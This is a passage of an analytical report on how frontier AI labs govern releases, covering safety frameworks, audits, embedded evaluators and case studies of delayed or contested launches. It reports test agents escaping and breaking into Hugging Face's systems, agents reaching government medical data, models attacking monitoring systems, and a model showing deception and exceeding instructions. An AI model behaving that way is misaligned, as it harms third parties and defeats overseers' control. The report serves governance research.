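Under this clause, the least careful developer sets the minimum level of protection. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival's block 60%. OpenAI could then lower its rate to 80% and still claim to be more protective than the rival. Other labs with similar clauses could do the same. The condition about overall risk should prevent most of this, since two weakly protected models are usually more dangerous than one, but OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that condition.

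The Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses a High model's safeguards. OpenAI has promised to announce an adjustment when it changes the required level of safeguards, but that promise doesn't clearly apply when the group decides in an ordinary review that a safeguard is sufficient partly because a rival has already released something similar.

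OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how quickly a framework can become outdated. In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By 18 August it was rewriting the framework. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking.

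The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, so the company could end the halt by writing the missing standard. OpenAI paused work on Astra and introduced new monitoring that checks every token (a small unit of text). Constantin reported that the monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs and became compulsory for the most capable training runs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. The system card is dated two days later.

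OpenAI made a real concession to safety by adopting monitoring that uses a fifth more computing power. It had reason to do so after the break-in, because it had not been running that monitoring on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's public explanation suggests that technical staff and executives were behind the change, and contains no evidence that policy staff pushed for it.

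Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the company had promised not to train or deploy models beyond certain danger levels unless it had the required safeguards in place. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also replaced the general promise to stop with regular public risk reports and a published list of safety goals.

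Anthropic gave several reasons. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Tests were also less decisive than the company had hoped, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. And one company might be unable to meet the strongest security standards without government help. Kaplan told TIME that stopping unilaterally would not have helped anyone.

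Chris Painter, METR's policy director, was more worried. He told TIME that without sharp thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. He also thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risks were not keeping up with the models.

Both sides have a point, but the revision clearly weakens the position of a governance manager inside the company. Under the old policy, the manager could argue that a launch had to wait because a required safeguard was missing. Now the manager more often has to persuade executives that the risk is too high, which is a matter of judgement. The risk reports help if critical readers outside the company take them seriously, but they are less useful in an internal argument the day before a launch.

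Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The two people who decided on releases could therefore also propose loosening the rules for them. OpenAI's procedure for the Preparedness Framework is similar, since the advisory group makes recommendations on changes and leadership decides. Material updates to the Frontier Governance Framework go to the board's safety committee for oversight, and OpenAI must publish the reasons within 30 days. The company can still weaken a rule, but the publication requirement makes it harder to do so unnoticed.

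### An auditor who reports to the board

One proposed remedy is internal audit, which is common in banks and listed companies. Internal auditors work for the company, or for a firm it hires, but report directly to the board. They check whether the company's controls work and whether people follow them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work at an AI developer.

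Auditors could examine the model itself, by checking whether the tests for dangerous abilities are valid. They could also examine the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, or the lab's governance, including release gates, the handling of disagreements and the power to override a recommendation.

Auditing a model gives the most direct information about how dangerous it is, but it requires scarce experts and can delay a launch. Its results go out of date quickly as people find new ways to defeat safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and their results last longer. Gomez and colleagues expect these audits to cause little friction because they add reporting duties without directly constraining the technical work.

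A governance audit would suit the problems described at the Musk trial. An auditor could compare the list of every model the company or its partners had deployed with the list of completed reviews, and ask about each gap. In the Indian case, this would have revealed a deployment with no prior review. In Murati's case, had she not intervened, an auditor could have asked for the legal department's written exemption, and the board would have received the answer from someone other than the chief executive.

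Annual audits may be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days, so three could happen before an audit does. More frequent audits would catch problems sooner but take more staff time. Giving auditors continuous access to test results and internal systems would be faster still, but would expose secrets that a thief or competitor would want to more people.

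Reporting to the board does not guarantee an auditor's independence, because a founder who dominates the board can weaken the auditor. Outsourcing the work entirely may give more independence, but it brings greater security risks. The researchers see advantages in having a chief audit executive inside the company work with outside specialists.

Their paper is a design study and doesn't test the idea at a lab. Even a good auditor would mostly establish whether the company followed its own procedure. If the chief executive read the advisory group's warning, accepted the risk and recorded the decision properly, the auditor might find nothing wrong. European rules may still encourage labs to try the idea. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must make the board or a similar body responsible for providing assurance about their risk management, but they can choose how to organise that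 assurance.

### Assessors from outside

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond internal audit by giving outside researchers access to parts of each company. Both had political as well as safety reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

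Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a team from METR "employee-like access". The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. It compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, although METR's access rests on a contract rather than legal authority.

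METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in categories agreed in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was deleted.

The first results suggest that the redaction categories can remove a great deal, even though they sounded narrow. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions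 about risk and to describe in general terms what was missing.

That is still better than disclosing nothing, because readers know that the evidence exists and that an outside organisation has seen it. But they have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one. Other experts cannot check which interpretation is best.

Anthropic keeps more control over some other evaluators. Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of that story, added that Anthropic acknowledged approving the reports of new evaluators. In a similar earlier exercise,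 for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers shared internal models and private information with METR, then approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published principles for outside assessors in September, which included time for it to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce for a pilot.

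*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes the terms of an outside review in unusual detail. Transluce staff will work on OpenAI's premises for six weeks from early December, reviewing some of the company's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. They will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends. It will cover the computing costs but won't pay Transluce or its staff, which removes one reason to please the company.

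Transluce writes its own report, and OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. If its researchers find something alarming in an unreleased model, they can warn OpenAI, but they cannot put public pressure on the company before the launch.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full report without redactions, and Transluce can take concerns to the committee directly. This may be the most useful part of the agreement, because it gives directors who can reverse a release decision information that doesn't depend on the chief executive's account.

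Many safety researchers were disappointed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee level" access, which Transluce says it isn't getting. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilot, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI can reply that the pilot is only a first phase. It and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027, although they haven't settled the details.

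None of these arrangements gives outsiders sign-off on a release. Assessors who change a release will probably do so by persuading executives, informing directors or making the company expect an embarrassing report. They could also give people inside the company more influence. If executives at Anthropic dismiss a governance manager's objection, the manager can now describe it to METR, which may put it in a public report if it falls outside the agreed redactions. Transluce plans to publish a list of the access it requested from OpenAI and was refused.

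## Releases that were stopped, delayed or limited

Release procedures show who could hold a model back, and cases in which a lab did so give some idea of who uses that power. Six cases are documented well enough to examine who objected, what power they had, what happened to the release and what else might explain the outcome. Policy staff feature prominently in only two.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. AI researchers at the time commonly published their models for anyone to download. OpenAI at first released only the smallest of four versions, with about 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It released the second in May, the third in August and the full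 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

Policy staff helped design this plan and defended it in public. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, helped write the announcement. Members of the policy team also led the writing of *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which explains two methods. Staged release left months between versions so that OpenAI could look for misuse before publishing a larger one. Partnerships gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions to study the risks.

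Researchers at Cornell asked readers to rate how credible they found the model's text. The second version scored 6.07 out of 10, the third 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small increase from the third version to the full model suggested that releasing the full model would add little to the danger from the version already in circulation. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of the full model, so withholding the original protected the public less than before.

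Without the policy team, OpenAI might have published everything in February, or withheld the full model with no timetable and no outside studies. Research leaders, including Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, also put their names to the announcement, and there is no public account of a disagreement between them and the policy staff. There is therefore good reason to credit the policy team with designing the delay, but less reason to credit it with the decision to delay.

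Critics accused OpenAI of staging a publicity stunt. The company already had a great deal of attention in February but still spent nine months on studies and partial releases. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the worry was reasonable, because OpenAI didn't know how text generated on demand would affect the systems people relied on.

### Claude in 2022

Amodei and Clark later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic with several colleagues. In spring 2022 Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. *Core Views on AI Safety* (Anthropic, 2023) explains that the company did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, by which time it thought the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

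OpenAI had worried about what users would do with GPT-2, while Anthropic worried about how other labs would respond to an impressive product. Anthropic's reason for holding back mostly stopped applying once ChatGPT had started a race between labs anyway.

No published account names a team that objected to releasing Claude. The founders appear to have made the choice themselves. Clark, who was in charge of policy, may well have argued for waiting, but as a founder with a share in the decision. Product policy managers at a large lab rarely have that standing.

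Part of the delay between spring 2022 and March 2023 might have happened even without Anthropic's caution. The company was about a year old and had no consumer product, so it would have needed time to build one even if it had been eager to launch.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that a data leak had revealed the month before. Anthropic said it decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. Mowshowitz described the danger as far more specific than it had been with GPT-2. The model would have given attackers previously unknown ways to break into every major operating system and browser.

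Mythos was the first model in years that a lab announced, described in detail and then declined to sell to ordinary customers. Mowshowitz also called it the first since GPT-2 that a lab had initially kept from the public altogether, which isn't quite right, since OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 on the first day and Anthropic held back Claude in 2022.

Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to help defenders find and fix security flaws before attackers could use them. Apple was one of the partners, according to MacRumors (2026).

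The case for restricting the model rested on its hacking ability, which technical staff test. The restriction was one of the strictest any lab placed on a model in 2026, but Anthropic has said that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. The company's leadership therefore went further than its written rules demanded, and a governance manager could not have forced the decision by citing the policy.

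Policy staff may have shaped the terms, since choosing the partners and deciding what they could do with the model is normally product policy work. Anthropic has not said publicly which team did it.

The restriction on this class of model lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) called the company's first Mythos-class model for everyone. Its safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological topics. The release was consistent with what Anthropic said in April, that it did not plan to offer Mythos Preview generally but hoped to deploy similar models once it had better safeguards. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, quoted that plan at the time and thought the risks credible and the trade-off reasonable.

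Commercial motives may have affected both decisions. Fortune (2026) noted that Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. A company preparing to sell shares wants both to look responsible and to sell its best product.

A shortage of computing capacity could also explain the narrow launch in April. The general release in June is slight evidence against this, although Anthropic might have added capacity in the meantime or made the new model cheaper to run.

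Government pressure became important only later. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had shut down Anthropic's flagship models by 16 June. That intervention followed a release the company had chosen to make, so it does little to explain why Anthropic had held back in April.

### Astra and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI slowed its Astra model in August 2026 for two overlapping reasons, and the dates make it possible to separate them to some extent.

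The first was the break-in at Hugging Face in July, when AI agents compromised the company's real systems while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and on a more capable unreleased one. Astra was not involved. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) counted at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered. OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

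After the break-in, OpenAI stopped some uses of its most capable models in its research systems, especially uses that let a model run code or reach the internet. It also paused certain training runs for two weeks, including some for Astra.

The second reason was Astra's own test results. On the evening of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for hacking, the highest in its safety framework, and announced this the next day. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and that it would work with government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model.

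Under the rules OpenAI introduced after the break-in, staff had to monitor training and evaluations that gave capable models access to tools. According to OpenAI, the 7 August finding of a possible Critical rating extended the monitoring requirement to every use of Astra with tools and led the company to apply its strictest security requirements to work on the model. A significant number of tasks were still on hold on 18 August. The company restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August.

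Astra went on general release on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. The delay can't be measured exactly because OpenAI had never published a launch date. Some of the 27 days would have gone into ordinary testing anyway, and the two-week training pause may have added to the delay before the announcement.

The extra work changed the model as well as its release date. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in its tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers gave each model very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI still initially limited access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

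The people who publicly described the slowdown held technical roles. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Boaz Barak, a safety researcher, wrote that he was proud of the company for erring on the side of caution. No public report describes a product policy or public policy team pressing for the delay.

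Governance work may still have mattered through the framework, which OpenAI first published in December 2023, long before any of its models came near the Critical level. Because of it, staff had a rule to apply on the night of 6 August and didn't have to argue from scratch that Astra needed extra protection, though they might have won that argument easily so soon after the break-in. Any credit would go to the people who wrote and maintained the threshold, and OpenAI has not said how much policy or governance staff contributed to that work.

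The government does not seem to have ordered the delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. But that same week officials had briefed some companies on a framework for evaluating models before release, and OpenAI had reason to show it could restrain itself.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it later that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked for without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

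The Hugging Face break-in had made that second fault especially worrying, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is a serious danger if it can break into other companies' computers.

Jain's reasons came from her technical staff's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI has not said whether her department recommended cancelling the launch, how executives reached the decision, or what part, if any, product policy or governance staff played.

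Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, anticipated the complaint that OpenAI was trying to excite investors by making its technology sound powerful. He answered that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The news also broke the day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, when the company would normally want something new to show, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic.

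Jackson still thought it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making the decision, because a competitor with the same test results might launch.

The company was also under pressure from other incidents. Its agents had got into Australian government medical data, and it did not tell officials for weeks. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model already on sale, made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. This pressure might have led executives to cancel a borderline model that they would have launched in a quieter week. If so, Jain's team would still deserve credit for finding the faults, but less for the decision to act on them.

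The release of this version of the model was stopped, but for customers the effect was closer to a delay, because OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 from the same underlying model.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In the sixth case, the head of a product policy team objected to a planned release, and the company later dropped it. This case is the best available test of whether such a team can stop a launch.

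Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults. He said OpenAI had made the chatbot restrictive because of concerns about users' mental health, had since dealt with the most serious problems, and could now "treat adult users like adults". The company planned to launch the feature in December but postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president in charge of product policy, told colleagues that she opposed ChatGPT's adult mode, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026, citing unnamed sources. *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, Landymore's summary of the story, says she thought the company's protections against child-exploitation material were too weak and doubted that it could keep adult content away from teenagers. TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's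 adult mode will be able to safely relax* adds that she reportedly expected this to be much harder than executives seemed to believe.

OpenAI dismissed her in early January, after a leave of absence, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," she told the *Journal*. OpenAI praised her contributions and denied that her departure was related to concerns she had raised there, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

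Her denial and the company's statement are public, but no evidence about the complaint itself has come out, so it is unclear who is right. Landymore noted that the executive had started a mentoring programme for women and hinted at a political motive, without offering evidence. The timing looks suspicious, but she could have lost her job for a reason unrelated to her opposition to the product.

Her objection did not stop the project while she was at OpenAI. In February, reporters still expected the feature to launch soon. OpenAI had missed the December launch date before it dismissed her, so she could have contributed to that delay, but none of the coverage connects her to it.

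A council that advised OpenAI on well-being also failed to stop the feature at first, though its members asked the company to reconsider. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that the members opposed the plan unanimously and that one warned OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach".

In late March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. The company said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The feature already had several other problems by then.

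OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and retraining them was harder than expected. When engineers used data that included such content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

The age check was unreliable too. OpenAI estimated users' ages mainly from their behavior, and The Decoder reported that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. With the reported 100 million underage users a week, that would let through about 12 million. Other outlets put the error rate at roughly 10% or slightly more. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reported that OpenAI called the rate normal for the industry and said it was working to improve it.

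Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation on erotic chat for what two people familiar with the matter called a "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggested that the investors' objection might have been the decisive one. Some staff doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission of benefiting humanity, and one senior employee left over it.

OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and several US states had passed or proposed laws requiring age checks for adult material. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) mentioned a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots and children, as well as the scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, which people had used to make fake sexual images of real people, including children.

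OpenAI was also dropping what Engadget called "side quests". In the same week, it announced it would close its video generator, Sora, to concentrate on its main products.

OpenAI would very probably have shelved adult mode even if Beiermeister had never objected, because the models produced illegal scenes, the age check let minors through, and investors saw little profit in the feature. Adult mode was still going ahead when she left, which suggests that the company would have launched it if her objection had been the only problem.

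Her warning about teenagers turned out to be well founded, but that doesn't show that she influenced the decision. She may have had influence that outsiders can't see. For example, her team might have pressed for the tests that exposed the age-check errors, or supplied arguments that the advisers and investors later used. Internal messages from late 2025 could show whether this happened.

The feature has not returned. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

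### How well the other explanations fit

Technical problems largely explain the end of adult mode. They also contributed to both Astra decisions, although safety and readiness overlap as explanations there, because a model that doesn't follow its instructions is both unsafe and unfinished. GPT-2, the first Claude and Mythos Preview all worked well enough for researchers or selected partners to use, so unreadiness explains much less in those cases.

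Of the possible explanations for these six decisions, a shortage of computing capacity has the least evidence. No lab gave it as a reason for any of them. Sora used a lot of computing power for the revenue it earned, which helps explain why OpenAI closed it, but adult mode would mainly have changed what an existing chatbot was allowed to write. The decision about Mythos Preview is the one that a shortage could most plausibly explain.

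Legal risk probably mattered for adult mode, given the lawsuits and the age-verification laws. It may also have mattered in the Astra case, since a company lawyer could have told executives that launching without the promised safeguards might break California's SB 53, though no lawyer is known to have done so.

A desire for publicity explains how labs announce their decisions better than it explains the decisions themselves. A lab can hold a model back for genuine safety reasons and still dramatize its dangers to get attention. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" on the day it launched, and a Critical rating for hacking did nothing to weaken that message. But OpenAI also reported great cost and delay to its research, which is a lot to accept for publicity alone. In the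 case of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newspaper broke the story before OpenAI confirmed it.

Recent incidents explain the start of the Astra slowdown particularly well, since the first training pause came right after the break-in. But incidents don't necessarily reduce the influence of staff. Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams gave ethics staff more freedom after bad press, and an incident at a frontier lab could likewise help a safety researcher win an argument they had been losing.

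The public record shows no direct government order behind the original restriction in any of the six cases. It is harder to rule out that labs acted because they expected government pressure. By August the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, so executives knew that officials might intervene again. Public policy staff would be the natural people to warn them, and a warning that led OpenAI to slow Astra would count as influence, but there is no public evidence of one.

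### How often a policy team made the difference

The evidence does not show that a policy or governance team determined whether a model was released or held back in any of the six cases. GPT-2 comes closest, because policy staff worked on the release plan and probably changed how the release unfolded. A policy executive objected to adult mode, but the other pressures were enough to explain the outcome.

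There is stronger evidence that technical safety staff influenced these decisions than that policy and governance teams did. Both Astra decisions were based on tests that the safety staff ran, and Mythos Preview was limited because of evidence of its hacking ability. Even in these cases, executives appear to have made the final decision.

| Date | Lab and release | Outcome | Team that objected | Who decided | Rival explanations |
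|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–November 2019 | OpenAI, GPT-2 | Delayed and released in stages | Policy staff and researchers together | Probably research leaders and executives | Publicity |
| Spring 2022–March 2023 | Anthropic, first Claude | Delayed | None named | Apparently the founders | No product ready to sell |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Limited to selected partners | None named; concern rested on technical tests | Anthropic's leadership | Computing capacity, publicity |
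| August–September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Delayed, then limited for advanced hacking | Technical safety and security staff | OpenAI's leadership | Hugging Face break-in, expected government review |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Stopped, with later versions planned | Technical safety staff | Probably executives | Recent incidents, product quality, publicity |
| October 2025–March 2026 | OpenAI, ChatGPT adult mode | Delayed, then shelved indefinitely | Head of product policy, advisers, other staff, investors | Probably executives | Technical faults, legal risk, low expected profit, change of strategy |

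## Releases that went ahead despite internal objections

Staff can fail to change a release in four ways. They may have no role in the decision, so nobody tells them about it or has to respond to their objections. The lab may consult them too late to change much. Someone more senior may hear their objection and overrule it. Or they may agree to something they should have opposed. A remedy for one failure can be useless against another, as when staff have a veto but approve of the product.

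Five launches between 2023 and 2026 illustrate these failures, and some illustrate more than one. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed employees, and each company disputes at least part of the criticism or has its own explanation.

### Outside the decision: Grok's image tools

xAI's chatbot, Grok, can create and edit pictures. In December 2025 xAI built the editing tools into Elon Musk's social network, X, where anyone could tag Grok in a post and ask it to change a photograph. Within weeks users were asking it to "undress" real women and, in some cases, children.

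Safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management that the tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, two people told Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (2026). Newly edited images of child abuse may escape detection because platforms typically find such material by comparing pictures with a database of known illegal images.

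But these teams worked for the social network, while xAI decided what images Grok would generate. They struggled even to find out which xAI team to contact. They also had little or no oversight of what Grok posted on X, according to *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* (Gold, 2026). xAI's safety team, which dealt with dangers such as cyberweapons, had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

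Even if the safety teams had found the right people at xAI, Musk could still have overruled them. One of Gold's sources said that staff had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content with Musk. Another said that Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator at a meeting shortly before the scandal.

The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said that he was not aware of any naked images of minors, that Grok would refuse illegal requests, and that the company fixed the problem whenever someone tricked Grok. xAI answered CNN's questions with an automatic email reading "Legacy Media Lies".

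After pressure from several governments, X first limited image editing to paying users. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, it later blocked edited pictures of real people in revealing clothing everywhere, and newly generated ones where they were illegal. In February 2026, Reuters found that the Grok chatbot would still produce sexualised images, even after reporters told it that the pictures would humiliate their subjects.

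A company can keep its safety team from being left out by refusing to launch any feature until the team has received a description of it and the name of someone who must answer their questions. Microsoft already requires employees to refer sensitive projects for review. A similar rule covering partners might have caught Microsoft's early use of GPT-4 in India. Requiring notice takes little effort, but it only gets objections to the right person.

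### One week for tests: GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI's testers knew GPT-4o was coming but could do little to affect its launch in May 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The complaints came from technical safety staff and were about the time they were given.

Three people said in a July 2024 Washington Post story, carried by the Sun Journal, that testers compressed the evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had chosen. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

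A representative of the Preparedness team agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. In April he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, had agreed that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. The team rehearsed for several weeks and arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work.

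The fallback plan makes the process look better than the party does, because a bad result could have changed which version customers received, even if the date was fixed. But that depended on someone recognising a bad result quickly, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time for analysis. Staff expected the model to pass, and the Post reported no finding that should have stopped it. More time probably would not have changed this launch, though it could matter a great deal for a more dangerous model.

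Labs could fix this by setting a minimum period between when reviewers receive the final model and when it launches. Suppose the tests take seven days, the advisory group needs three to read the results, and engineers would need 14 to repair a serious fault. A lab that hands over the model ten days before a fixed launch date has time to find the fault but not to repair it. With 24 days, it could do both and keep the date. The ethics staff in the interview studies had the same difficulty because product teams often consulted them at the end of development.

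A fixed waiting period puts a lab at a disadvantage in a race because it delays every model, including the harmless ones. A tested fallback version is a reasonable second best if it is good enough that executives would use it.

### Overruling the reviewers: Google's Bard

Google was cautious about chatbots before 2023. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, two Google researchers began pushing to release a powerful one more than two years before ChatGPT became famous, then left when management stalled it. Google had a governance team, Responsible Innovation, which reviewed projects against the company's published AI principles. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024) credits the team with stopping the release of image generators and voice-synthesis algorithms that people could have used for deepfakes.

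Those blocks are some of the better evidence that a governance team can stop a release. But the accounts of them lack detail, and Google's executives were in no hurry at the time, so they might have held the tools back anyway.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red". Its leaders decided that the public might forgive flaws in products if Google called them "experiments", according to Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). That December, Jen Gennai, the director of Responsible Innovation, told her team that it might have to compromise. Products would still need a perfect score on child safety, but "80, 85 percent, or something" on fairness might be enough for a launch.

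Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met a council of research and safety executives and told them that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard for release. Gennai later described the meeting to her staff, in a recording reviewed for The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* (2023). By her account, Walker's message was "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line". Walker ran the global affairs division, which included Gennai's team, so the reviewers worked under an executive who was pressing for release.

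One employee who tried Bard reported that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another reported that its scuba-diving advice could kill someone. In February an employee posted "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in an internal group, where nearly 7,000 people saw it. In March two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the launch.

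Two people told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. She replied that reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". In a statement to Bloomberg, she said the decision was not hers alone and that she had sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who chose a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

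A former employee later dismissed her explanation in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'* (2024). Google responded that the claims were old, came from one person, and misrepresented how it launches products.

Gennai did not deny in either statement that she had removed the recommendation, and her point about the reviewers' role is a reason for removing it. The accounts conflict over whether she played down the risks, which only the two versions of the document could settle. If the recommendation was missing, the senior leaders may have approved the launch without knowing that two reviewers had advised against it.

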